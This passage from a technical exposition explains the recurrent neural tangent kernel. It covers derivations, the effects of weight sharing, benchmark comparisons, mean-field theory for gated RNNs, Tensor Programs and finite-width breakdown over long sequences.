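Two backpropagated vectors have an overlap of order one only if they have passed through $W^\top$ the same number of times. The recursion for $\Pi_{t,s}$ adds one to both indices at each step until one of the sequences reaches its end. If both sequences end together, the last overlap is that of the readout $v$ with itself, which is of order one. If one ends first, the overlap is between $v$ and a vector that has passed through $W^\top$ at least once more. These behave like unrelated random directions in $n$ dimensions, so their overlap is of order $1/\sqrt n$ and vanishes as $n \to \infty$.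 Hence $\Pi_{t,s} = 0$ unless $T - t = T' - s$, and only pairs of steps equally far from the ends of their sequences contribute.

### The sum over steps

The gradient with respect to $\omega$ is a sum over time steps, $\frac{\sigma_w}{\sqrt n}\sum_t \delta_t h_{t-1}^\top$. The inner product of two such gradients is therefore a double sum,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T'} (\delta_t\cdot\delta'_s)\,\frac{\sigma_w^2}{n}\,(h_{t-1}\cdot h'_{s-1}) \;\to\; \sum_{t,s}\Pi_{t,s}\,\sigma_w^2 A_{t-1,s-1}.$$

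The input weights give the same double sum with $\sigma_u^2\, x_t\cdot x'_s/m$ in place of $\sigma_w^2 A_{t-1,s-1}$, and the bias gives it with $\sigma_b^2$. The three factors add up to $\Sigma_{t,s}$. The readout's own gradient adds $\mathcal K$. With $\tau = T'-T\ge 0$, most of the double sum vanishes, leaving

$$\Theta(x,x') = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Pi_{t,t+\tau}\,\Sigma_{t,t+\tau} + \mathcal K(x,x').$$

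Alemohammad and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that, for any two fixed sequences, the recurrent network's empirical NTK at initialisation converges to this kernel as $n\to\infty$. With several layers, the kernel also sums over layers. With several outputs, each one learns separately with the same kernel. A network with 1,000 hidden units already matched the formula closely on a pair of sequences of lengths 3 and 2.

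The recursions can be illustrated with a ReLU network that has $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, $\sigma_u = \sigma_v = 1$ and no bias, applied to the sequences $x = (1,1)$ and $x' = (1,-1)$. At step 1 the variances and the covariance are all 1. At step 2 both variances are 2, and the covariance is $1 - 1 = 0$. So $\mathcal K = 1/\pi$, $\Pi_{2,2} = 1/4$ and $\Pi_{1,1} = 2\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14 = 1/4$. The kernel between the two sequences is $\tfrac14\cdot1 + \tfrac14\cdot0 + 1/\pi \approx 0.57$, compared with 2.5 for either sequence paired with itself.

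### Sequences of different lengths

Most kernels compare vectors of a fixed size, so sequences of different lengths need padding first. The RNTK instead aligns the two sequences at their last steps. If $x$ has three steps and $x'$ has five, the formula pairs $x_3$ with $x'_5$, $x_2$ with $x'_4$ and $x_1$ with $x'_3$. The first two inputs of $x'$ are unpaired and affect the kernel only through the variance of the hidden state of $x'$, which depends on their norms.

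If the network has no bias, its hidden state starts at zero, and $\phi(0)=0$, then zeros at the front of a sequence leave the hidden state at zero until the first real input arrives, so they don't change the output. In that case, the RNTK for sequences of unequal length is the equal-length RNTK after padding the shorter sequence with zeros at the front.

### Two steps, by hand

The role of weight sharing is easiest to see in a linear network with two steps, scalar inputs, no bias and every variance scale $\sigma$ equal to 1. The input weights are then a single vector $u$, and

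$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\, v\cdot\big(W u\,x_1 + u\,x_2\big).$$

There are three gradients to compare.

The readout's gradient is $(Wu\,x_1 + u\,x_2)/\sqrt n$. Its inner product with the same quantity for $x'$ is

$$\frac{|Wu|^2}{n}\,x_1x_1' + \frac{|u|^2}{n}\,x_2x_2' + \frac{u^\top W u}{n}\,(x_1x_2' + x_2x_1').$$

The first two coefficients tend to 1. The third contains $u^\top Wu$, a random number with mean zero and size about $\sqrt n$, so the coefficient shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

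The input weights' gradient is $(W^\top v\,x_1 + v\,x_2)/\sqrt n$, which gives

$$\frac{|W^\top v|^2}{n}\,x_1x_1' + \frac{|v|^2}{n}\,x_2x_2' + \frac{v^\top W v}{n}\,(x_1x_2' + x_2x_1').$$

The gradient with respect to $\omega$ is $v u^\top x_1/n$, which gives $|v|^2|u|^2x_1x_1'/n^2 \to x_1x_1'$.

Adding up the limits,

$$\Theta(x,x') = 3\,x_1x_1' + 2\,x_2x_2'.$$

The general formula agrees: $\Pi$ is 1 throughout, $\Sigma_{1,1} = x_1x_1'$, and both $\Sigma_{2,2}$ and $\mathcal K$ equal $x_1x_1' + x_2x_2'$.

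If the network used separate input weights, $u_1$ and $u_2$, for the two steps, their gradients would occupy different blocks of the gradient vector, and the term with $v^\top Wv/n$ would not arise. That term is the whole contribution of sharing the input weights, and it vanishes as $n \to \infty$. The readout's cross term doesn't come from sharing, since the unshared network also has one, $u_1^\top W^\top u_2/n$, which vanishes too. At $n = 500$ the sharing term has a typical size of 0.045, compared with coefficients of 2 and 3. Its sign is random, so at finite width sharing is as likely to push the output in the wrong direction as in the right one.

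### During training

Theorem 2 says that the kernel stays where it started. Suppose the RNTK matrix on the training inputs $X$ has a positive smallest eigenvalue, and train by gradient flow. Then, with high probability,

$$\sup_\tau \frac{\|\theta_\tau - \theta_0\|}{\sqrt n} = O\!\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big), \qquad \sup_\tau \big\|\hat\Theta_\tau(X,X) - \hat\Theta_0(X,X)\big\| = O\!\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big),$$

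where $\tau$ is now training time. (The theorem also caps the learning rate, which only matters for finite steps.) The first statement means that the whole weight vector, which has length about $n$, moves by a bounded distance. Spread over the $n^2$ entries of $\omega$, that is about $1/n$ per entry. So the trained network is the linearised model, and its predictions are kernel regression with the RNTK.

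The proof adapts the one Lee and colleagues used for feedforward networks, adding new bounds on how quickly the gradient can change as the weights move. The adapted proof has two gaps that matter later.

- It assumes that $\dot\phi$ is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes at a bounded rate. ReLU's derivative jumps from 0 to 1, so the theorem as proved doesn't cover ReLU, the nonlinearity in all the main experiments.
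- The constants depend on the length of the sequence. The induction multiplies its bound on the pre-activations by at least $3\sigma_w C$ at each step, where $C$ bounds the slope of $\phi$. With $\sigma_w = C = 1$ and 100 steps, that is about $5\times10^{47}$.

The second gap does not matter if the sequence length is fixed while the width goes to infinity, as in the theorem. For a network of given width, the theorem is of very little use for long sequences. Allen-Zhu and colleagues had already proved bounds polynomial in $T$ for ReLU networks, though with only $W$ trained, so the exponential growth probably comes more from the simplicity of the proof than from the network's behaviour.

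### Weight sharing drops out

By Theorem 3, a network with separate weights at each time step converges to the same RNTK as a network that shares them, provided the inputs have the same length. The proof compares the two kernels' double sums over $t$ and $s$. When $t=s$, the recursions are identical. When $t\ne s$, $\Sigma_{t,s}$ is zero without sharing but generally nonzero with it, because the hidden states at different steps then come from the same matrix. This difference doesn't affect the kernel, because $\Pi_{t,s}$, which multiplies $\Sigma_{t,s}$, is zero in both networks.

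There is another way to see it. Alemohammad, Balestriero and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced Recurrent Neural Tangent Kernels for Non-Time-Series Data*, rewrote the equal-length kernel as a single forward pass:

$$\Psi_t = \Sigma_{t,t} + \sigma_w^2\, B_{t-1,t-1}\,\Psi_{t-1}, \qquad \Theta = \mathcal K + \sigma_v^2\, B_{T,T}\,\Psi_T .$$

This is the layer-by-layer recursion that Jacot and colleagues found for feedforward networks, except that a new input enters $\Sigma_{t,t}$ at each layer.

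Theorems 2 and 3 together imply that the two networks learn the same function from the same data. This should worry anyone who wants to use the RNTK to explain recurrent networks, because the usual reason to share weights is that what a network learns at one position then applies at others. For example, a network that has learned to respond to a word early in a sentence shouldn't have to learn it again for the end. The two-step kernel has no such transfer. For the sequences $(a,0)$ and $(0,a)$ it equals $3\cdot a\cdot0 + 2\cdot0\cdot a = 0$, so training on one has no effect on the output for the other.

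The result depends on where the output comes from, though. Suppose the same readout $v$ acts on every hidden state and the network adds up the results, so that $f = v\cdot(h_1+h_2)/\sqrt n$. The same calculation now gives

$$5\,x_1x_1' + 2\,x_2x_2' + 2\,(x_1x_2' + x_2x_1')$$

with shared weights, and only the first two terms if each step has its own input weights. Sharing survives the infinite-width limit here, and the kernel between $(a,0)$ and $(0,a)$ is $2a^2$. Alemohammad and colleagues noted that the terms between different steps no longer vanish with a shared readout. They chose separate readouts for each step, partly because the shared version needs to store a $T\times T\times N\times N$ array for $N$ training sequences. With separate readouts the kernel is a sum of last-step kernels, and sharing drops out again.

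In the kernel limit, weight sharing plays no role in learning when the network reads its output from a single state. *Unified field theoretical approach to deep and recurrent neuronal networks* (2021) uses methods from statistical physics to reach the same conclusion for the NNGP kernel, again only for a single time point. Alemohammad and colleagues measured the RNTK on 50 random signals of five steps and found that finite networks approach the limit at similar rates with and without sharing, whereas the 2021 paper found that, for the NNGP kernel, a recurrent network typically converges more slowly than one without sharing. Neither result covers networks that learn features. Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found in *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* that weight sharing does change what those networks learn.

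### Which time steps count

For fixed data, the RNTK depends only on the nonlinearity and four numbers: $\sigma_w$, $\sigma_u$, $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_h$, the scale of a random initial hidden state. ($\sigma_v$ only rescales the kernel.) Alemohammad and colleagues studied how these numbers affect the kernel's sensitivity to each time step. They defined the sensitivity to step $t$ as the size of the derivative of $\Theta(x,x')$ with respect to $x_t$, and averaged it over 10,000 pairs of random sequences with 100 steps.

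For ReLU, the sensitivity is nearly flat across time steps at $\sigma_w = \sqrt2$, $\sigma_u = 1$ and $\sigma_b = \sigma_h = 0$. The last steps dominate if $\sigma_w$ is slightly lower, and the first steps dominate if it is slightly higher. Flatness is more fragile for the error function, an S-shaped nonlinearity. It occurs near $\sigma_w = 1$, and any change in $\sigma_w from there shifts sensitivity toward the last steps. A non-zero $\sigma_h$ reduces the influence of the first inputs, because their effect is then mixed with that of a random starting state.

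The linear network explains why $\sigma_w$ has so much influence. Repeating the two-step calculation for $T$ steps gives $x_tx_t'$ the coefficient

$$\sigma_w^{2(T-t)}\,(T-t+2).$$

With $T = 100$ and $\sigma_w = 1$, the first input has a coefficient of 101 and the last has 2. The first coefficient is about 724 at $\sigma_w = 1.01$ and about 14 at 0.99. At 0.9 it is below one ten-millionth, so the early inputs contribute almost nothing to the kernel. In a ReLU network the factors $\sigma_w^2B$ are below 1 for sequences that aren't parallel, which offsets some of the growth towards early steps.

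Alemohammad and colleagues suggest choosing the initial scales in advance so that the sensitivity is flat across time steps, unless one knows which steps matter. This avoids a search over settings, which takes a lot of computation for kernels. A somewhat awkward practical consequence for the theory is that what a lazy recurrent network can remember depends on the second decimal place of its initial scale, and training can't correct this because the kernel stays fixed.

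### Fifty-six time-series datasets

Alemohammad and colleagues, who published the paper at ICLR in 2021, tested the RNTK on 56 classification datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection of time series. They used each kernel in a support vector machine, a classifier that needs only the similarities between examples, and compared the results with those of three recurrent networks trained in the usual way: a ReLU network with Gaussian initial weights, a ReLU network whose recurrent matrix starts as the identity, and a GRU.

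| Method | Mean accuracy | Average rank (1 is best) | Settings searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNTK | 80.15% | 2.38 | 4,500 |
| Gaussian (RBF) kernel | 78.15% | 2.89 | 90 |
| Ordinary NTK | 77.74% | 3.00 | 2,700 |
| Polynomial kernel | 77.69% | 3.46 | 150 |
| GRU | 69.50% | 4.21 | 32 |
| RNN, identity start | 63.08% | 5.21 | 32 |
| RNN, Gaussian start | 55.98% | 5.86 | 32 |

The last column multiplies out the grids of settings in the paper's appendix, including the support vector machine's own cost parameter.

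The comparison with other kernels is more informative. The RNTK beat the ordinary NTK, which treats the whole series as one long vector, by 2.4 points, so the recurrent structure seems to help a little. It also beat the much older Gaussian kernel by 2.0 points, but it was tuned over fifty times as many settings. The wider search is legitimate because the settings were chosen by cross-validation on the training data, but it still gave the RNTK an advantage.

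The 10.7-point lead over the GRU is harder to interpret because the datasets were small, and fixed features are most competitive when there is too little data to learn better ones. Alemohammad and colleagues kept to datasets with fewer than 1,000 training samples and, apart from two with 1,024, fewer than 1,000 time steps, because kernel methods quickly become intractable beyond that. They say that trained recurrent networks usually need a lot of data and so do poorly here, and they leave a comparison on larger datasets to future work.

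The gap between the two methods also varies widely across datasets. The GRU did better than the RNTK on about 16 of the 56, by 15 points on one set of lightning recordings (76.7% against 61.6%). But it scored 24% against the RNTK's 90% on Fish, a dataset of fish outlines, and 40% against 90% on OliveOil. A score of 24% suggests that the network failed to train. Training stopped after five epochs without improvement on the validation set, and the search covered only 32 combinations of depth, width and learning rate, so some of the gap probably comes from optimisation rather than from what a GRU can represent. The GRU won on both datasets with 1,024 steps, though by only 0.2 points on one of them. These are the longest sequences in the set, where gates should help, but two datasets are weak evidence.

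A second set of tests used the RNTK's ability to compare sequences of different lengths. One task was to predict the next value of a noisy sine wave from 20 training segments of varying length, and the other was to predict Google's share price. On the sine wave, the RNTK did better than the other kernels, which needed zero padding, and its lead grew as the lengths became more varied. Its advantage over them weakened when the noise was strong, perhaps because the recurrence accumulates noise from every step. On the share price, it was again the best kernel, but repeating the previous day's price beat every kernel. These tests included no trained networks.

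The follow-up paper by Alemohammad and colleagues applied recurrent kernels to 90 small datasets with no time order, feeding in the columns of each table one at a time. The best version, which processed the columns in both directions, had a mean accuracy of 82.34%. All ten methods in the comparison, including random forests and the ordinary NTK, scored between 80.9% and 82.4%. Since recurrent kernels did about as well as the other methods on data without time order, their success on time series may come partly from being good general-purpose kernels for small data.

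These results don't show that kernels beat trained recurrent networks in general. The computation needed for the kernel grows with the square of the number of training samples, so the method is hardest to run on large datasets, where trained networks improve most. The baselines also leave out networks that were standard for long sequences, such as the LSTM. The RNTK itself covers only the simple recurrent network, and Alemohammad and colleagues left kernels for gated networks to later work.

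The last row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with the theory. The RNTK is the infinite-width limit of the Gaussian-initialised RNN, with the same ReLU nonlinearity and the same scaling of the initial weights. If a few hundred units were enough to be near that limit, and training went as the theory describes, the two should have similar accuracies, but they differ by 24 points. Width may not be the whole explanation, because the RNN was trained using an adaptive optimiser with early stopping, while the RNTK was used with a support vector machine. Still, the experiment gives no evidence that networks of 50 to 500 units behave like the kernel, and Alemohammad and colleagues leave open which of the RNTK's properties carry over to finite networks.

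## Gated networks and long sequences, 2018 to 2026

The recurrent neural tangent kernel (RNTK) describes only simple recurrent networks, while people who work with long sequences mostly use gated ones. In a simple network, each unit applies a fixed function to one Gaussian input, so the covariance of the hidden states at each step depends only on the previous step's covariance and the new inputs. A kernel for gated networks is harder to derive because each unit multiplies its old state by a gate. The covariance recursion then requires joint expectations of gate and state, such as $\mathbb E[u\,u'\,h\,h']$, where $u$ and $h$ are the gate and state in one sequence and $u'$ and $h'$ are their counterparts in another.

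### Memory in a network with one gate

Chen, Pennington and Schoenholz (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of RNNs*, worked this out for a stripped-down network that they call the minimalRNN:

$$u_t = s(W h_{t-1} + U \tilde x_t + b), \qquad h_t = (1-u_t)\odot \tilde x_t + u_t \odot h_{t-1} .$$

Here $s$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a number between 0 and 1, and $\tilde x_t$ is the input after a trainable layer has mapped it to $n$ entries. A unit keeps its old value when its gate is near 1 and takes the new input when the gate is near 0.

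Now run two sequences through the same random network. Multiplying out $h_t h'_t$ gives a "keep" term, a "replace" term and two mixed terms, which average to zero if the new input is uncorrelated with the old state. Chen and colleagues also treat the gate and the state as independent, which splits the joint expectation into a product:

$$Q_t = Q_{t-1}\,\mathbb E[s(z)s(z')] + R_t\,\mathbb E[(1-s(z))(1-s(z'))].$$

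$Q_t$ is the covariance of the hidden states and $R_t$ that of the inputs. The gate inputs $z$ and $z'$ are jointly Gaussian. The bias sets their mean $\mu_b$, and their covariance depends on $Q_{t-1}$ and $R_t$. To justify the split, Chen and colleagues drew new weights for the network at every step.

The recursion determines how long the network retains information about early inputs. Suppose two sequences differ only at the start. The correlation between their hidden states moves towards a fixed value, and once it gets there, it no longer reflects the early difference. Near that value, the remaining gap is multiplied by $\chi$ at each step, so a memory lasts for about $\tau = -1/\log\chi$ steps.

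A simple network reaches $\chi = 1$, where $\tau$ is infinite, only on a narrow boundary in the space of initial scales, and only if the two sequences receive identical inputs. When the inputs differ, the boundary disappears and the memory is always finite. In the minimalRNN, $\chi$ approaches 1 as $\mu_b$ grows, for any inputs. If the random part of the gate's input is small, $\chi$ is roughly $s(\mu_b)^2$, which gives a memory of about 28 steps at $\mu_b = 4$ and about 200 at $\mu_b = 6$. Raising $\mu_b$ also weakens each new input, which enters the state with a weight of only 0.25% at $\mu_b = 6$.

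When evaluated for two identical sequences, $\chi$ is also the factor by which the average squared length of a gradient changes at each backward step. Even when $\chi = 1$, some directions can stretch while others shrink, and this spread grows with the length of the sequence. Chen and colleagues show that a positive gate bias can make the spread arbitrarily small. The simple network needs orthogonal initial weights and finely tuned scales to do the same.

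They tested the memory time $\tau$ by showing a network a handwritten digit as its first input, followed by 10 to 1,000 random inputs, and asking it to classify the digit at the end. With separate weights at each step, $\tau$ closely matched the length of the longest sequence on which training succeeded. With shared weights, the numbers shifted but the pattern held. The minimalRNN trained over a much wider range of initial scales than the simple network, even though it was trained for 100 steps and the simple network for 1,000.

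Gates seem to help mainly by making the network easier to train. A minimalRNN language model with 20 million weights reached a test perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower is better) of 89.9. The GRU reached 89.8 and the LSTM 83.8, so the minimalRNN's single gate worked about as well as the GRU's two but not as well as the LSTM.

*Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of LSTMs and GRUs* (Gilboa, Chang and colleagues, 2019) extended the theory to the GRU, the LSTM and the peephole LSTM, whose gates read the memory directly. For the GRU and the peephole LSTM, the mean, variance and correlation of the state at one step determine those at the next. In the standard LSTM, the gates read the output $h_t$, while the memory is a sum of products of all the earlier gates, so the recursion depends on the whole history and Gilboa and colleagues approximate it. With initial scales chosen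 to bring $\chi$ just below 1, a peephole LSTM learned digit sequences that were too long for it to learn from a standard initialization.

### Why sharing weights matters more with gates

Both papers use new weights at every step for convenience. Even at infinite width, this changes the covariance of two hidden states at the same step in a gated network, but not in a simple one.

A unit's state $h$ at step $t-1$ depends on its earlier gates. If the network shares $W$ across steps, the inputs to those gates are correlated with the input to the gate $u$ at step $t$, because they are computed with the same row of $W$. The gate and the state are then dependent, so $\mathbb E[u^2h^2]$ does not equal $\mathbb E[u^2]\,\mathbb E[h^2]$.

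An extreme case illustrates how large the effect could be. Suppose every gate is either 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the gates at different steps are independent, a unit still holds its first value after ten steps with probability 1/1,024. If each unit's gate has the same value at every step, the probability is 1/2. Real gates lie in between. In simulations with 8,192 units, Chen and colleagues found that separate and shared weights gave similar results for many settings, but the results diverged in the chaotic phase, where small differences between sequences grow.

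### Writing any network as a short program

Greg Yang's Tensor Programs papers gave an exact treatment with shared weights. *Tensor Programs I* (2019) covered the forward pass, showing that a randomly initialised network of any standard architecture, including the GRU and the LSTM, becomes a Gaussian process as its width grows. *Tensor Programs II* extended the analysis to the backward pass, and so to the NTK.

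The idea is to write the network's computation as a list of vectors with $n$ entries, starting from random matrices and random vectors, and to allow only two operations for making new ones:

- multiply an earlier vector by one of the matrices or by its transpose;
- apply a fixed function, entry by entry, to one or more earlier vectors.

Gates fit because the second operation can take several vectors at once, and multiplying a gate by a state is the function $\psi(a,b) = ab$. The backward pass uses the same two operations, with $W^\top$ in place of $W$.

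Yang then proves that, at large width, the entries of each vector $x$ in any such program behave like independent draws of one random variable $Z^x$, and any average over units converges to the corresponding expectation. Applying a function to each entry of $x$ applies the same function to $Z^x$. For a matrix $W$, the variables $Z^{Wx}$ and $Z^{Wy}$ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E[Z^xZ^y]$, even if $x$ and $y$ depend on $W$. Results from two different matrices are independent.

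For this purpose, $W$ and $W^\top$ count as different matrices if the readout weights are independent, have mean zero and appear nowhere else, as in the previous section. The theorem itself uses a more general condition, that every vector $W^\top$ multiplies changes sign when the readout weights do and no vector $W$ multiplies depends on them. Backpropagation meets the first part because every gradient is linear in the readout weights. The functions must also grow no faster than a polynomial, which holds for the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent, ReLU and their derivatives.

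The recipe for the NTK follows. Go through the network one weight matrix at a time and list every place where it computes some $y = Wz$. The gradient for $W$ is a sum of outer products, one per use, so the kernel is a sum over pairs of uses:

$$\Theta(x,x') = \sum_{W}\;\sum_{\substack{y = Wz\\ y' = Wz'}} D_{y,y'}\,C_{z,z'} \;+\; \text{bias terms}.$$

$C_{z,z'}$ is the limiting average of $z\cdot z'$ over units, from the forward pass. $D_{y,y'}$ is the same average for the gradients with respect to $y$ and $y'$, after scaling them up by $\sqrt n$. For a simple recurrent network, the kernel reduces to the double sum over time steps in the RNTK. Yang proves that the kernel converges only at initialisation and defers training to a later paper.

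### The GRU's kernel

Yang writes out both passes of the GRU in this form. In the notation used here, with $\zeta_t$, $\rho_t$ and $\gamma_t$ for the inputs to the update gate, the reset gate and the proposed new state, the forward pass is

$$h_t = (1-s(\zeta_t))\odot h_{t-1} + s(\zeta_t)\odot\tanh(\gamma_t), \qquad \gamma_t = W_h\big(s(\rho_t)\odot h_{t-1}\big) + U_h x_t + b_h .$$

The two gate inputs come from $h_{t-1}$ and $x_t$ through their own matrices, $W_z$ and $W_r$ for the state and $U_z$ and $U_r$ for the input. For the backward pass, let $dh_t$ be $\sqrt n$ times the gradient of the output with respect to $h_t$. Then $dh_T = v$, and

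$$dh_{t-1} = (1-s(\zeta_t))\odot dh_t + \text{terms that pass through } W_z^\top,\ W_r^\top \text{ or } W_h^\top .$$

The first term is the direct path that lets gated networks avoid vanishing gradients, and it changes the kernel. In a simple recurrent network, two backward signals overlap only if they have passed through $W^\top$ the same number of times, so weight sharing does not affect the RNTK when the output comes from the last state. In a GRU, part of the signal skips the matrices, so $dh_{T-1}$ contains a multiple of $v$. This multiple overlaps with $dh_T = v$, so pairs of different time steps contribute to the kernel.

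A toy version can be worked out by hand. Fix the update gate at one half, drop $W_h$ and the hyperbolic tangent, and use scalar inputs with a shared input vector $u$. After two steps,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,v\cdot u\,\big(\tfrac14 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2\big), \qquad \Theta(x,x') \to 2\,\big(\tfrac14x_1+\tfrac12x_2\big)\big(\tfrac14x'_1+\tfrac12x'_2\big).$$

Between the sequences $(a,0)$ and $(0,a)$ this kernel is $a^2/4$. The simple network's kernel for the same pair was zero, and the gated network's would also be zero if each step had its own input weights. A lazy gated network can therefore apply what it learns at one position to another, which a lazy simple network with a last-state readout can't do. The theorem that showed weight sharing to be irrelevant doesn't extend to networks that add to their state instead of overwriting it.

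Gating makes the kernel integral much harder to compute. A simple recurrent network needs an expectation over two Gaussian variables at each step, which has a closed form for ReLU. A GRU unit's state after 100 steps depends on 100 update-gate inputs and 100 proposal inputs, all correlated over time, so comparing two sequences means averaging over about 400 variables. One can estimate this average by random sampling, but it has no closed form like the one for ReLU.

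The table lists what these papers computed for each network.

| Network | Covariance of hidden states | NTK |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Closed form for ReLU | Closed form for ReLU, tested on 56 datasets |
| minimalRNN | Recursion with separate weights, from Chen and colleagues | None |
| GRU | Recursion with separate weights, from Gilboa and colleagues; code for the shared-weight NNGP kernel with *Tensor Programs I* | Yang proves that a limit exists and writes out both passes, with no worked kernel |
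| LSTM | Approximate recursion with separate weights, from Gilboa and colleagues | Yang proves that a limit exists, without writing out the passes |

Yang derives NTKs for fully connected, simple recurrent, convolutional, transformer and batch-normalised networks, and checks the formulas for the recurrent, transformer and batch-normalised cases with simulations at widths from 64 to 8,192. None of these papers compares a gated network's NTK with a trained GRU or LSTM, so the experiments that support the kernel view of recurrent networks all use simple recurrent networks, the recurrent architecture that people use least.

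### Pooled and bidirectional kernels

In their follow-up paper, Alemohammad and colleagues derived two other, much easier extensions of the RNTK, one for networks that read the sequence in both directions and one for networks that pool their outputs over all time steps.

A bidirectional network runs a second recurrent network, with its own weights, over the reversed sequence and adds the two outputs. Since the two halves share no weights, the cross terms vanish at infinite width, and the kernel is

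$$\Theta^{\text{bi}}(x,x') = \Theta(x,x') + \Theta(\bar x,\bar x'),$$

where the bar marks a reversed sequence. Pooling with a separate readout for each step gives a sum of last-step kernels, as in the previous section, and needs sequences of equal length because the number of readouts is fixed.

If the steps share one readout, the backward recursion becomes $\Pi_{t,s} = B_{t,s}(\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\Pi_{t+1,s+1})$, with $\Pi$ equal to zero beyond the end of either sequence. Each step adds a contribution from the readout, so $\Pi_{t,s}$ is no longer zero when $t$ and $s$ are at different distances from the end.

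On the 90 small datasets without time order, neither extension clearly helped. The plain recurrent kernel, with the reading direction chosen on validation data, had the highest mean accuracy. The bidirectional pooled kernel reached at least 95% of the best method's accuracy on 79 datasets and the plain kernel on 78, a negligible difference.

The experiment also can't show whether the NTK was the right kernel. For each architecture, Alemohammad and colleagues tried both the NTK and the NNGP kernel, which corresponds to training only the readout, and kept whichever did better. The reported accuracies therefore don't separate the benefit of training the recurrent weights from that of good random features.

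### When the sequence grows with the width

All the limits discussed so far fix the sequence length and then send the width to infinity. In practice the width is a few hundred or a few thousand, and the sequence can have as many steps. The linear recurrence $h_t = W h_{t-1} + x_t$ is simple enough to show how the limits fail in this case, and it is also a building block of state space models such as Mamba.

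Bar, Seleznova and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Glorot Initialization for Long-Range Linear Recurrences*, studied the largest eigenvalue of $W$ under Glorot initialisation, a standard choice that draws the entries of $W$ with variance $1/n$. The size of this eigenvalue approaches 1 from above as the width grows, with an excess of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to a slowly growing logarithmic factor. The infinite-width limit hides this excess, because all the eigenvalues then lie within the unit circle, which suggests that signals stay stable. For a real matrix of width 10,000, their formula gives an average size of about 1.0082. Multiplying by this value at every step gives a factor of 2.3 after 100 steps and about 3,500 after 1,000.

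Bar and colleagues propose shrinking $W$ slightly, so that its largest eigenvalue usually falls just below 1. This helps keep the signal from exploding, but the network slowly loses memory. In their experiments, the rescaled networks stayed stable and trainable on long sequences where the standard initialization made the signal explode.

Their argument gave only a rough lower bound on the growth. Seleznova (2026), in *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?*, found the exact answer for complex Gaussian weights, which are common in modern linear recurrences. Let $Q_{n,k}$ be the expected squared size of a unit's activity after $k$ multiplications by $W$, starting from an input with average squared size 1. Then

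$$Q_{n,k} = \frac{n\,(P_+ - P_-)}{(k+1)(k+2)}, \qquad P_\pm = \prod_{j=1}^{k+1}\Big(1\pm\frac jn\Big).$$

The proof expands $\|W^kx\|^2$ into products of $k$ entries of $W$ and $k$ complex conjugates, then counts the ways to pair every entry with a matching conjugate, since a product with no such pairing averages to zero. With a separate matrix for each step, an entry can pair only with a conjugate from the same step, which leaves one pairing and $Q_{n,k} = 1$ exactly. With a shared matrix, entries from different steps can pair too, and all $k!$ pairings contribute. Each extra pairing contributes a term of order $1/n^2$ or less, but these terms add up. The formula gives $1 + 1/n^2$ after two steps and $1 + 5/n^2$ after three. For larger $k$ the excess is roughly $k^4/(24n^2)$ until it becomes noticeable at $k$ of about $\sqrt n$.

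There are therefore three regimes:

- When $k$ is much smaller than $\sqrt n$, the infinite-width result holds and $Q_{n,k}$ stays near 1.
- When $k = c\sqrt n$, $Q_{n,k}$ converges to $\frac{2}{c^2}\sinh\big(\frac{c^2}{2}\big)$ as the width grows.
- When $k$ is much larger than $\sqrt n$, $Q_{n,k}$ diverges, at first like $\frac{n}{k^2}e^{k^2/2n}$.

At a width of 10,000, where $\sqrt n$ is 100, the exact formula gives:

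| Steps | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected squared activity | 1.04 | 1.82 | 9.9 | 177 |
| Same, at infinite width | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Feedforward networks can be far deeper before finite-width effects become important, which happens when the number of layers is comparable to $n$, here 10,000. Even then, the average squared activity stays stable and only its fluctuations grow. The difference comes entirely from the recurrent network's use of the same matrix at every step, and a theory that takes the width to infinity first can't capture it.

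This may partly explain the gap between the RNTK and the trained networks in the earlier time-series experiments. The trained networks had 50 to 500 units, and some of the sequences had about 1,000 steps. At 500 units, $\sqrt n$ is about 22, and Seleznova's formula gives an expected squared activity of about 770 after 100 steps. The trained networks used ReLU and real weights, so this number doesn't carry over directly. However, Seleznova proves that activity grows at least as much with real weights as with complex ones in linear networks, and in simulations it grew faster in ReLU networks than in linear ones.

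For the linear recurrence, backward signals follow the same law as forward ones. The NTK is a sum of products of forward and backward overlaps, so its infinite-width formula should also fail at around $\sqrt n$ steps, though Seleznova doesn't calculate the kernel. If so, a sequence ten times as long needs a network a hundred times as wide to keep the formula equally accurate. Chung and colleagues compared gated and simple networks on speech recordings of 8,000 steps. For $\sqrt n$ to equal 8,000, a network would need 64 million units, and its recurrent matrix would have about $4\times10^{15}$ entries.

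Neither paper on linear recurrences derives a threshold for gated networks. A gate that mostly keeps the old state weakens the part of the signal that passes through $W$, so the breakdown probably comes later in a GRU with a suitable bias than in a linear recurrence. Seleznova's results also apply only to random initial weights and do not establish how long a sequence must be before training departs from the kernel regime.

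## Infinite-width limits in which hidden states change, 2020 to 2026

The kernels in the previous sections all come from scaling a network's signals by $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is its width, and keeping the learning rate fixed. Chizat and colleagues had shown that a one-hidden-layer network with a different factor can learn features at infinite width. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) classified the scalings for fully connected networks of any depth and proved that every usable one gives either feature learning or a fixed kernel. The paper appeared at ICML in 2021 as *Tensor Programs IV*, part of a series by Yang.

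### A family of scaling rules

A scaling rule in their family is a set of exponents $a_l$, $b_l$ and $c$. Layer $l$ has weights $W^l = n^{-a_l} w^l$, where $n$ is the width and $w^l$ are the trained parameters. The entries of $w^l$ start as Gaussian draws with standard deviation $n^{-b_l}$, and the learning rate is $\eta n^{-c}$, with $\eta$ independent of $n$.

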